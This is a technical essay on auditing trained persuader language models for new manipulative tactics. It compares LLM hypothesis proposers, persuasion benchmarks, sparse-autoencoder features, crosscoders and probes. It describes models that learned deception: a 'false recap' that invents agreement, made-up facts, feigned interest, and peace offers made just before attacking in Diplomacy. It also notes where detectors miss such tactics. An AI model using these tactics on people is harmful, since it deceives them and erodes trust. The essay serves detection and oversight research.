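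An auditor can create similar pairs by giving both persuaders the same partial dialogue and having each write the next turn. This also controls for the extra honest recaps a more successful persuader makes, but it can't reveal tactics that take several turns.

VibeCheck's settings would need to change too. It discards any scale on which the models differ by less than 0.05, so it would discard the recap, which scored 0.024.

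The most useful test for an auditor compared VibeCheck's findings with those of human annotators. Earlier research had identified ten differences between human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, using 200 annotators. VibeCheck found eight of them. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts, and that it sticks to the literal question where people pick up on hidden meaning. Dunlap and colleagues attribute both misses to the GPT proposer, since they concern GPT's own weaknesses. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor also learned to use invented facts, so a proposer that overlooks them is a poor choice for auditing persuaders.

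*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) describes HypoGeniC as generating and filtering rules with something like a multi-armed bandit, a method that gives more trials to options that have done well so far. This saves money, but a rare tactic that does badly in its first few trials might never get more.

Existing benchmarks of hypothesis generation provide little evidence about how well a model analyzes conversations. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) lists HypoBench, which has 194 datasets, and argues that benchmarks based on real data generally don't fully specify the mechanism behind the data. Without that, nobody can say for certain what a system missed. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data with hidden rules, some of which apply only to one subgroup. A tactic aimed only at vulnerable listeners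 has the same structure as a subgroup rule, but these datasets are tables, and reading dialogue is a different skill.

### Ten strategies from political conversations

The closest example in persuasion research is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. The models argued about whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition.

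The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Conversations with chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. The advertisement against the minimum wage failed to play, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier study. The chatbots again had the larger effect, at 13.6 points compared with 5.9 for the advertisement. The comparison is a little unfair to the advertisements because the one on tuition lasted 43 seconds, while a conversation could last more than eight minutes.

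The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and used mostly newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these averages are wide, but Claude also came first and Grok last or nearly last in the first experiment.

Half of the chatbots got a plain instruction to persuade. The others got an information prompt, which told them to rely on new facts and evidence. In earlier research this had been the most persuasive of eight prompts. Here its effect depended on the model:

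| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| Grok 4 (first experiment) | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 |
| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 0.104 | 0.137 |

The figures are shifts in the share of people holding the chatbot's position, so 0.127 means 12.7 percentage points. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise, but the prompt clearly made both GPT models less persuasive.

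To explain such differences, Chen and colleagues drew strategies from the conversations rather than starting from a list. They chose five comparisons, such as GPT-5 with the plain prompt against GPT-5 with the information prompt. For each one, they gave GPT-5 mini ten conversations from each side and had it list three likely causes of the difference in persuasion. After five such batches, it picked out the causes that kept coming up. Chen and colleagues merged overlapping causes and ended up with ten strategies. They dropped an eleventh, confidence, because its ratings hardly varied.

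GPT-5.2 then rated all 4,790 recorded conversations from the second experiment on each strategy, from 1 (absent) to 5 (pervasive). (A figure caption lists the rater as GPT-5.) A research assistant checked 100 of them. The middle column below shows how far attitudes moved on a five-point scale for each extra rating point. The last column shows agreement between the model and the assistant, measured by a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

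| Strategy | Attitude change per point | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Urging action outside the chat | +0.379 | 0.94 |
| Rapport and affirmation | +0.121 | 0.66 |
| Treating the talk as joint problem-solving | +0.113 | 0.49 |
| Asking about the person's situation | +0.085 | 0.50 |
| Answering the person's specific points | +0.082 | 0.70 |
| Appeals to morals and values | +0.043 | 0.58 |
| Offering alternatives or a compromise | +0.026 | 0.76 |
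| Named sources and numbers | +0.007 | 0.90 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | −0.117 | 0.22 |
| Arguing and rebutting | −0.334 | 0.72 |

Named sources and numbers had no significant association with attitude change, which may help explain why the information prompt gave no overall advantage. The assistant and the model agreed so little on hedging that the hedging result means little. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different readings of the instructions, with the assistant giving more weight to uncertain language and the model to trade-offs. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves unclear exactly what the rating measures.

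The strategies at the top and bottom of the table may be results of persuasion as much as causes. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a senator once the other person has come around, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps objecting. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the figures as causal. GPT-5's average rating for urging action was 0.61 points higher with the plain prompt than with the information prompt. Multiplying that difference by 0.379 gives 0.23, almost the whole 0.24 gap in attitude change between the two prompts. But GPT-5 also argued more with the plain prompt, by 0.52 points, which by the same reasoning should have made it less persuasive by 0.17. Together, the two differences predict a gap of only about 0.06, so both figures can be causal only if something else accounts for the rest.

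Five of the ten tactics have no obvious entry among Zeng's 40 techniques: asking about someone's situation, answering their specific points, urging action, hedging and rebutting. A generous labeler could fit one or two of these under existing entries. Citing sources and appealing to values have close counterparts in Zeng's list, and compromise, rapport and joint problem-solving have looser ones in negotiation, affirmation and alliance building. Chen and colleagues don't compare the ten with a taxonomy, so this matching is a rough judgment.

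So about half of the ten are new to the list, but none looks new to the literature. For example, calls to action and rebuttals have long been used in advertising and debate. Several of the ten are also broad styles of conversation, closer to "is friendly" than to a specific tactic like the false recap. This is only weak evidence that the models had no new tactics, because the search was likely to miss them.

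In one published example, a chatbot arguing against the tuition policy says it is "glad we're on the same page" and then urges the participant to contact their representatives. The excerpt leaves out what the participant had just said, so the remark may be accurate or a false recap. The conversation got the top rating for urging action, arguing and moral appeals, but none of the ten strategies covers claiming an agreement that doesn't exist.

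### Getting the proposer past the obvious

Some of this comes from the question Chen and colleagues asked. They told GPT-5 mini how persuasive each set of conversations was and asked it for the causes. A model trained on a lot of text about persuasion can answer that largely from general knowledge. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) likewise distinguishes between what a proposer takes from the examples and what it already assumes about the task. An auditor should ask only what differs and not reveal which set came from the trained persuader.

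As with the descriptions for clustering, the auditor can ban textbook terms such as "commitment". The model may then just use synonyms ("gets a promise"), so each hypothesis should also take the form "after the listener does X, the speaker does Y". For example, "After the listener shows general interest, the speaker states an amount and a date as already agreed" is hard to confuse with an ordinary request.

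*From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery, describes a study in which more worked examples made the hypotheses correct more often but less novel. Since the validator removes wrong hypotheses anyway, an auditor looking for new tactics can put few sample hypotheses in the prompt, or none.

A small sample is a harder limit. If the proposer reads 20 turns from the trained persuader at a time, and 3% of that persuader's turns contain a false recap, a batch has only a 12% chance of containing two or more. A single recap is little evidence of a pattern. The auditor's 1,000 turns make 50 batches, of which about six would contain at least two recaps.

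Six chances may be enough, unless the system then keeps only differences that recur across batches. VibeCheck keeps the differences that come up most often across its batches, and Chen and colleagues kept causes that were consistent across batches. A tactic that appears in 15% of dialogues would appear at least twice in 46% of batches of ten dialogues, and there is a 42% chance that it would do so in three or more of five batches. Filtering by recurrence is sensible for finding the main differences between models, but an auditor should send every distinct hypothesis to the validator, even one that came up only once.

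The choice of transcripts also limits which tactics the comparison can find. Chen and colleagues' five comparisons used at most 500 of the 4,790 conversations, and none involving Gemini 3, so their list could not have included a tactic that only Gemini 3 used.

Giving the proposer the texts that its earlier hypotheses don't explain, as VibeCheck does, stops it from reporting length repeatedly. This helps less with rare tactics than the VibeCheck results might suggest. If false recaps are as common in short turns as in long ones, they still make up only about 3% of the turns that length doesn't explain. The auditor could select texts better by using a classifier trained to tell the two models' turns apart. Zhong, Snell and colleagues used a classifier of this kind to choose the most distinctive texts for their proposer. The auditor could pick turns that the classifier confidently attributes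 to the trained persuader but that no accepted hypothesis fits.

Clustering is another way to concentrate the examples. If a proposer were given the 180 turns in the recap cluster and 180 turns from elsewhere, almost every text in the first set would contain the pattern. The proposer's description might still be too general, so the rule about textbook terms also applies here.

The last problem is that the proposer and the validator may miss the same tactics. If both come from one model family, and neither classifies an inaccurate summary as a way of influencing someone, the proposer won't suggest it and the validator won't detect it. Running the whole procedure again with a second family takes little compute compared with training a persuader. The auditor should pool the hypotheses from both runs instead of keeping only those that both families propose, since the aim is to catch what one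 family misses. Both families should also differ from the persuader's, given what VibeCheck's GPT proposer missed about GPT.

Different model families are still trained on much the same writing about persuasion, so quotations are a useful further check. For each turn that fits the recap hypothesis, the validator must quote the supposed agreement and the listener's words that come closest to supporting it. A program checks that both passages appear in the dialogue. A person can then compare the listener's "sounds like a good cause" with the supposed agreement to "$10 a month, starting in June" in a few seconds, without trusting either model's judgment of what counts as agreement.

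## Finding tactics through features inside a model

A language model that proposes differences can only report what it puts into words, but it represents much more while it reads. For each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, that reflect the subject, tone and purpose of the text so far. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites these activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Many features match a single concept, such as text in Arabic or citations in scientific papers. An auditor can therefore tag every turn with thousands of concepts, without choosing them in advance, and see which tags become more common after training.

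### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, converts the activations *x* for a token into a list of feature values *z*, most of them zero. In the second half, the decoder, each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as *x*. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts both halves to minimize:

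loss = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant, λ, times the sum of the feature values, which discourages the SAE from using more features than it needs. Many recent SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero, as Peng, Movva and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026).

Suppose a model had only two activations per token and its SAE had three features:

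- "mentions an agreement", with direction (1, 0)
- "names an amount of money", with direction (0, 1)
- "announces terms as settled", with direction (0.6, 0.8)

While the model reads the false recap from the fundraising experiment, its activations are (3, 4). The SAE can reconstruct them perfectly in two ways. With λ = 0.1, the losses are:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4), loss = 0 + 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7

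5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), loss = 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

Using the third feature alone lowers the loss by 0.2, so training favors it, but the reduction occurs only on texts like this one. If people rarely announce unagreed terms in the SAE's training text, the SAE can lower its average loss more by using the third feature for something common. It will then represent the recap with separate features for an agreement and an amount, rather than with a single feature for the tactic.

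An SAE finds features before they have names, whereas researchers using a taxonomy start with names and look for examples. To name one, researchers show a language model some texts in which the feature is active and some in which it isn't, then ask what the first group has in common. This is called automatic labelling, or autointerp.

### Tagging transcripts with a reader model

The SAE can come from a different model than the one under audit. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass texts through a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE has 65,536 features. They take each feature's highest value across a text's tokens and convert it to a yes or no for whether the text has the feature. To compare two sets of texts, they subtract the share of texts with the feature in one set from the share in the other, as one would for a written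 hypothesis. Because the reader needs only text, this also works on models whose weights are secret.

They first tried the method on film descriptions from different genres and on answers in different tones, where they knew the true differences. GPT-5 scored each of the top five features 1 if it matched the true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some labels were rather indirect. For example, a feature for an organized tone was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content".

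One of their comparisons closely resembles the auditor's. It was between Vicuna-7B, a chatbot, and LLaVA-Next, a model for images and text that developers built by training Vicuna-7B further. Using features to compare the two models' answers to 1,000 chat prompts, the researchers found odd fragments containing "nobody" or "everybody", which were 8.6 percentage points more common in LLaVA-Next. For instance, after a standard refusal of a sexual request, it added "nobody likes a dirty talker". Few people would think to test for that, so the result is good evidence that features can reveal an unexpected effect of training, though the effect here was a glitch.

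Using the features also produced more specific hypotheses than having language models compare the answers directly. For example, the features yielded "asking clarifying question" where the language models wrote "flawed reasoning". Direct comparison used two to eight times as many tokens, and the difference grows with the number of comparisons because the feature method can reuse one set of tags for all of them.

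For the fundraising experiment, the auditor should give the reader model the whole dialogue so far but count only features active on the persuader's words. The model's activations at "we've settled on" depend on all the preceding text, so a feature could in principle distinguish a false recap from an honest one. The tool that Jiang, Sun and colleagues used accepts at most 2,048 tokens, which is enough for a short dialogue but not for a long negotiation.

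Message length can distort the comparison. A longer turn has more tokens, so any given feature has more chances to become active. If the trained persuader writes longer messages, most of its tags may become more common even if nothing else has changed. The auditor can correct for this by comparing turns of similar length or by including length in the statistical model that selects the features.

### Finding unusual combinations

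Features can also help with a tactic whose parts are familiar. Jiang, Sun and colleagues looked for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance, using normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If *p*(*i*) is the share of texts with feature *i*, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share with both features, then:

NPMI = ln[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) × *p*(*j*))] / −ln *p*(*i*, *j*)

A value of 0 means the features are independent, and 1 means they always occur together. Suppose both the starting model and the trained persuader mention an agreement in 10% of turns and an amount of money in 8%. For the starting model, both occur in 0.8% of turns, exactly what chance predicts, so NPMI is 0. For the trained persuader, both occur in 3%:

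NPMI = ln[0.03 / (0.10 × 0.08)] / −ln 0.03 = 1.32 / 3.51 ≈ 0.38

The combination of the two features has become almost four times as common, although neither feature has become more common overall. Counting them separately would not show this change. This kind of change produced the false "I agree" followed by a counter-offer.

In a test of this method, the researchers hid ten artificial texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules with slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the pairings. A language model reading the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on their order. The result is encouraging for finding rare tactics, because the artificial texts made up only 1% of the collection.

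For real text, however, they concentrated on pairs with an NPMI above 0.6, which would exclude the pair in this example. An auditor should instead look for the pairs whose NPMI rose most between the two models. Roughly 61,500 labelled features form about 1.9 billion pairs, so the NPMI of some pairs will rise sharply by chance, and the auditor has to check the selected pairs on new scenarios.

### Features that predict reward

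An auditor may also want to know which features correlate with success. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains an SAE on the embeddings of a set of texts, selects the features that best predict an outcome, and has a language model turn each one into a hypothesis. Its datasets include news headlines, with reader engagement as the outcome, and speeches in the US Congress, with the speaker's party as the outcome. A second paper, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, reports that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives without an SAE, and that raters found them more helpful. Movva and Peng worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment.

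The method can select features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero and keeps a few features that predict well together. This gives the auditor a short list, but it can hide a new tactic. If the trained persuader usually combines the false recap with a request for monthly payments, both features will predict reward about equally well. The lasso may then keep the request and drop the recap, because the recap adds little information once the request is included. The auditor should also list the features that correlate strongly with each selected one.

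The selection step can also control for confounds. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes that this step accepts any statistical model, so a researcher can include other variables. In the fundraising experiment, these would be the listener type and the turn's position and length.

### Comparing the persuader's own activations

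An auditor who has the weights of both the starting model and the trained persuader can compare what happens inside them, a method called model diffing. Both models read the same dialogue, so any difference in their activations comes from training.

Examining features is useful mainly because activations can contain information the text doesn't show. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which a model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, and further experiments confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A similar analysis of the persuader could check whether it represents the listener as undecided while writing "we've settled on $10 a month". If it does, the recap is probably not just a misreading of the conversation.

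The simplest approach is to apply an SAE trained on the starting model to both models. But if training has created a new direction in the persuader's activations, this SAE has no feature for it. The only sign of the new direction may be that the SAE reconstructs the persuader's activations less accurately on some turns, so those turns are worth reading.

A crosscoder avoids this limit by learning from both models at once. It has one set of feature values for each token, but each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. A typical loss is:

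loss = squared error for the starting model + squared error for the persuader + λ × Σ (feature value × combined length of its two directions)

If a feature's direction has a length of 0.9 for the persuader and 0 for the starting model, the feature looks like a product of training. That can be misleading, because the penalty removes weak directions. Suppose that whenever the feature has a value of 1, the starting model's activations contain the same direction at a small length *s*. Giving the feature a length *d* for that model costs:

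(*s* − *d*)² + λ*d*

The best choice is *d* = *s* − λ/2, or 0 if *s* is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the crosscoder drops any trace shorter than 0.1. A weak habit that training strengthened will then look as if training created it. The auditor could make this mistake with the false recap, which the starting model already uses in 0.6% of its turns.

Model diffing also finds changes unrelated to influence, such as a preference for shorter sentences. Jiang, Sun and colleagues compared only the text that models wrote, so their results provide little evidence about how well features work on a persuader's own activations.

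### Probes need a name first

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. A researcher supplies texts with and without the concept, and training finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates them. Running a probe on a large number of turns takes little compute, but someone has to choose the concept first.

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, with about 100 examples per category. They used one probe to sort a persuader's strategy into appeals to logic, emotion or credibility, and they argue that all other strategies fit into these three categories, which Aristotle proposed. The probe does closed-set labelling inside a model, with a shorter list than usual.

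The probe's three probabilities always add up to 1, so it has to score a turn that contains none of the three strategies as a mixture of them. This may explain why, in one of the paper's examples from PersuasionForGood, the probe gave a moderately high probability of a credibility appeal early in the conversation, although no clear appeal to credibility occurred before the tenth turn. The false recap would presumably get a similar mixture.

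Another probe estimated whether the listener had been persuaded. It detected a refusal correctly, but its estimate rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!", so it evidently responded to politeness as if it were agreement. A probe can still be useful after a search. Once the auditor has described the false recap and collected 100 examples, a probe could look for it in all the remaining turns. The training examples should include polite endings and honest recaps so that the probe doesn't learn to detect those instead.

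### The Diplomacy study

Yan and colleagues used a reader model to follow the training of their Diplomacy player. They took 36 game records from each of the first 25 batches of their successful run and as many from the failed one, 1,800 records in all. A record had around 50,000 tokens. The reader was Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of about 262,000 features. Their main analysis had four steps:

1. Record the 250 strongest features for each token, and keep only the tokens that the player wrote.
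2. Combine each feature's values over a game and measure how closely the result tracks the batch number.
3. Have a language model label the features that track it best and rate from 1 to 5 how much each reveals about the player's behavior. Drop those rated below 3.
4. Have a language model group related features that change in the same direction, and write one hypothesis for each group.

They call the groups meta-features. In an example from their instructions, one feature covers words such as "our" and "my", and others cover phrases such as "work together" and "I propose". These features are unremarkable separately, but together they describe language used to build an alliance.

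For comparison, a language model summarized each game, then each batch of summaries, and proposed hypotheses from the results. Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses automatically by giving three language models two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which was later, first without a hypothesis and then with one. A hypothesis passed if it made the models' answers significantly more accurate. Three developers of the training environment also rated whether hypotheses were helpful and clear, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

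| Source of hypotheses | Passed the automated test | Helpful | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Meta-features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Meta-features clearly did better on the automated test than single features or summaries. With so few hypotheses, the gap between those two could easily be due to chance. The improvement seems to come from grouping, because meta-features passed about equally often when the researchers skipped the filter for interesting features. Adding features from other layers and other sizes of Gemma raised the share only to 94%.

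The test can make a false hypothesis look useful because it compares a passage where the relevant feature was highly active with a random one. Suppose the player mentions Napoleon equally often throughout training. The late passage, chosen for its high activation, will mention him, and the random early one usually won't. A model given the hint "mentions Napoleon more as training progresses" will then answer correctly, even though the hint is false. When Yan and colleagues chose both passages at random, the average gain from feature-based hypotheses fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 percentage points. That is reassuring about the average, but the 90% figure comes from the easier version, in which one passage was chosen for high activation.

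The short passages also put the summaries at a disadvantage. One summary-based hypothesis, among the study's most interesting for someone looking for influence tactics, was that the player increasingly proposed peace just before attacking. Checking this requires both the message and the later military order, which may be thousands of tokens apart, so failing the test is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The developers, who didn't depend on such short passages, rated the summaries slightly higher than the meta-features.

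#### Hints that made people worse

Yan and colleagues also gave the same kind of task to 32 volunteers. Each person judged five pairs of passages without a hint, then the same pairs with a hypothesis. For 10 of the 18 hypotheses, accuracy with the hint was below the average without hints:

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with hint | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims territory ("my territory") | Meta-feature | 100% | +52 points |
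| Focuses more on fighting Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Speaks as an emperor | Meta-feature | 83% | +35 |
| Issues ultimatums | Meta-feature | 80% | +32 |
| Offers one favor for another | Meta-feature | 46% | −2 |
| Deceives other players more | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Writes in foreign languages | Meta-feature | 20% | −28 |
| Has less trouble submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 meta-features helped, compared with one of the six hypotheses from summaries. Yan and colleagues conclude that even interesting features can be "worse than useless" to people. The foreign-language hint shows how this can happen. Several of its pairs contained no foreign language, so relying on the hint could not help with them.

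The negative results are less certain than they look. Every reported gain equals the accuracy with the hint minus 48%, apart from rounding. The 48% appears to be the average for all pairs without hints, although the study was designed to compare the same pairs with and without a hint. If the pairs for a hypothesis were unusually hard, the hint could appear to lower accuracy even if it had no effect. Each hypothesis also had only five pairs and, on average, at most nine answers with the hint. With eight answers, someone guessing would get two or fewer right 14% of the time.

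An auditor should still take the result seriously, because nearly all the meta-features had seemed useful in the automated test. Before using a feature to recognize a tactic, people should try applying its description to new transcripts that the feature didn't help select.

#### An emperor and a repetitive diarist

The imperial persona that the summaries had missed consisted of four features, including ones for references to Napoleon and aristocratic titles. Two of the four, for empire and royal titles, rose sharply at the 13th step of training. Keyword counts and embeddings showed a similar rise, so the increase wasn't just a quirk of the sparse autoencoder.

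The researchers didn't test whether opponents reacted to the Napoleon persona, so we don't know whether it influenced anyone. The player may have adopted it just because it represented France. The persona might fall under authority impersonation in Wei and colleagues' extended list, though the player really does command France in this game. Most of the other patterns are familiar negotiating tactics, such as ultimatums, exchanges of favors and alliances against a common enemy. The study therefore shows that features can reveal behavior nobody was looking for, but it offers little evidence that they can find a tactic nobody has described.

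The duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward, are a better example of a surprise. The researchers noticed them by hand while following up a feature for duplicate messages. A second feature tracked the duplicate entries, and searches for repeated text confirmed both patterns. A persuader that learned to overstate agreement with its listener might also overstate it in its own notes, so an auditor should read those too.

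#### The prompting experiment

To see whether the hypotheses were useful for playing, Yan and colleagues put ten of them in the instructions of a model that had not trained on the game, with three sample passages for each. Its average score was 43.65, compared with 38.20 for the same model without them, a rise of 14.2%. They report *t* = 2.91 and *p* = 0.006, which doesn't match the number of games they describe. If the reported spreads of 8.06 and 2.24 are standard deviations, then with *n* games per condition:

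*t* = (43.65 − 38.20) / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / *n*)

The *t* statistic is 2.91 with 20 games per condition, but the paper describes 20 games in total. With ten per condition, *t* is 2.06 and *p* is just above 0.05. Yan and colleagues repeat the 14.2% figure in their ICLR conference abstract without giving the number of games. Until someone clarifies that number, the evidence for the improvement is suggestive at best.

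It also provides little evidence about individual features. Two of the ten hypotheses, about fighting Germany and taking risks, match hypotheses from the summaries, not the SAE. Some sample passages also don't fit their headings. One under "Calculated Risk-Taking" gives the priority as "secure safe moves, avoid early conflict". The model may have benefited from seeing 30 passages by a trained player, regardless of their headings.

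### Detecting known concepts and finding unknown ones

Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained one set of classifiers on SAE features and another directly on the activations. To see whether adding the SAE to five standard methods helped, they chose the method that did best on validation data for each question and measured its accuracy on separate test data.

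The SAE was chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, but including it among the options slightly lowered average test performance. The researchers expected it to help more when examples were scarce, one answer was rare or some labels were wrong, but it gave no meaningful improvement in any of these cases. Classifiers based on features also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

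Peng, Movva and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern known concepts. When a researcher already knows what to look for, an SAE has no obvious advantage, because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. It is more useful for suggesting concepts when the researcher doesn't know. On this view, the SAE is needed only for that step. A language model or a person can then label the texts directly for a suggested concept, and an unreliable feature does no lasting harm because the labels will reveal the mistake.

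This division of the work is sensible and suits the auditor's situation, but direct labelling catches only one kind of error, a feature that seemed to change and didn't. It misses any tactic whose feature never made the list, and those are the tactics the auditor most wants to find.

Suppose a feature is active in all 180 false recaps and nowhere else. Its rise after training has a *z* of 5.3, the same as the recap cluster. A search through 65,536 features needs a *z* of about 4.9 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, so the feature passes. If it is active in only half the recaps from each model, *z* falls to 3.7 and the auditor misses the tactic. The feature might miss half the recaps because it is a poor detector, or because the SAE has divided them between two features, perhaps one for amounts and one for dates. In the second case, grouping related features into meta-features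 before testing would restore the full count.

Peng, Movva and colleagues also use "unknown" in a weaker sense than an auditor might expect. They mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question, though the concept itself "may be well understood". For example, surprise is a familiar idea, but a researcher might not know that it makes people click on headlines. An auditor could use an SAE that is good at such discoveries to learn which familiar tactic has become more common. Finding a tactic that is new to the literature is harder, and they give no direct evidence that an SAE can do it.

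### Is the dictionary another fixed list?

A trained SAE's features don't change when it reads new text. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) observes that the hypotheses from a ready-made SAE were effectively set when it was trained on text other than the data being studied. In that sense, an auditor who tags transcripts with an existing SAE is again using a fixed list, though one with tens of thousands of entries instead of 40.

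The list may even lack the entries an auditor most needs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of their SAE's 65,536 features. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, which made the SAE, had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". If those included features for manipulation, a search with this SAE would be worst at finding manipulative tactics.

Still, features are more flexible than the entries in a taxonomy, because nobody has to define them in advance and a turn can activate many at once. An unlisted tactic made of familiar parts can show up as an unusual combination of features, as in the NPMI example. The hardest tactics to find this way are those that depend on a distinction the reader model doesn't represent, such as whether the listener really agreed.

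*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports that earlier studies found SAEs can learn different features even when only the random seed differs. Broad features in a small SAE can also split into narrower ones in a larger SAE. A pattern that one SAE represents with a single feature may therefore be spread across several features in another.

Their own results are more encouraging. They trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger one. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The theory behind these tests predicts that an SAE learns the most common concepts in its training text first, and rarer ones only as it grows. The third feature in the small numerical example is likewise worth having only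 if the pattern is common enough.

Features that appear in every sparse autoencoder (SAE) are likely to be the common ones, and a tactic that few people use would be among the last that a general SAE learns. An auditor who keeps only these shared features will get more reliable results but may discard a new tactic. It is better to pool the candidates from several SAEs and test each one separately.

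The auditor can also train an SAE on the persuaders' dialogues, as Movva and colleagues did with their headlines and speeches. The false recap is probably very rare in general text but makes up 1.8% of turns in the fundraising experiment, so an SAE trained on these dialogues is more likely to learn a feature for it. The auditor should train it on turns from both models, using only the discovery half. With 10,000 turns from 250 scenarios, many features may describe the scenarios instead of what the persuader does, the same problem that topics cause in clustering.

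A feature that tracks the right pattern can still get the wrong name. Jiang, Sun and colleagues normally label a feature from ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't. If the first ten are false recaps and the others are about cooking or football, the label "seeks commitment" separates the two groups perfectly. Nothing in these examples requires a more precise label, and this one would also score highly in a test on further random phrases.

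Better counterexamples can prevent this. The auditor can give the labelling model false recaps that activate the feature, along with honest recaps and ordinary requests for commitment that don't. "Seeks commitment" then fits both groups, so the model has to describe what sets the false recaps apart. The examples should come from the persuader's dialogues, because a feature labelled "contract terms" from general text may be active in those dialogues mainly when the persuader invents an agreement. Jiang, Sun and colleagues took a step in this direction by relabelling the 200 features that differed most between their models before turning them into hypotheses.

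## Deciding whether a candidate is new, and what the search missed

The auditor of the fundraising persuader now has one strong candidate, the false recap. Before calling it new, the auditor has to check whether someone has already described it under another name. Even a hundred failed searches for an earlier description would only make novelty more likely, because a single match in an old sales manual would disprove it. The auditor also needs to estimate roughly how many other tactics the original search missed.

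### Grading a candidate

The grading takes five steps:

1. Define the candidate in plain words, without any textbook term.
2. Compare the definition with every entry in several taxonomies joined together.
3. Have coders who don't know where the examples came from try to place them on the list, with "none fits" as an allowed answer.
4. Search other fields, such as sales and interrogation, for the same move under a different name.
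5. Assign one of the three grades: new to the list, new combination or new to the literature.

The definition can take the same form as a hypothesis ("after the listener does X, the speaker does Y"), but it should also state what the listener would have to do to resist. The definition of the recap could be "After the listener has shown only general interest, the speaker states particular terms as if the two had already agreed to them, so the listener has to contradict the speaker to refuse."

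The recap contains two moves that may have different histories. Someone who says "I'll put you down for $10 a month" assumes a decision that the listener hasn't made. Someone who says "So we've settled on $10 a month" also misreports the conversation. The auditor should search for each move separately and for the pair.

For the joined list, the auditor can start with Zeng's 40 techniques, the 42 from Muir and colleagues and the 64 from Kellermann and Cole. Two recent lists are worth adding. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) uses 41 strategies to label conversations about donating to charity, and *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores chatbots on 15 kinds of manipulation. Together the five lists have 202 entries. Many are duplicates, but these only add reading time, and merging them first could remove the one detail that matches the candidate.

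Lists from different fields cover different tactics. Yue and colleagues drew partly on research into models that play strategy games, so their list includes bluffing and "feint and bait". The 2017 negotiation agents feigned interest in a worthless item, which looks like an example of "feint and bait".

A very broad entry such as "misrepresentation" could include almost any false statement. If that counted as a match, almost no deceptive tactic would be new. A reasonable rule is that an entry matches only if someone who had read nothing else would probably think of the candidate. The auditor can test this by having a language model write 50 examples from the entry's definition. If the candidate is a recap of an agreement that never happened, and none of the examples is such a recap, the entry is too broad to count as a match.

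### Letting coders answer "none fits"

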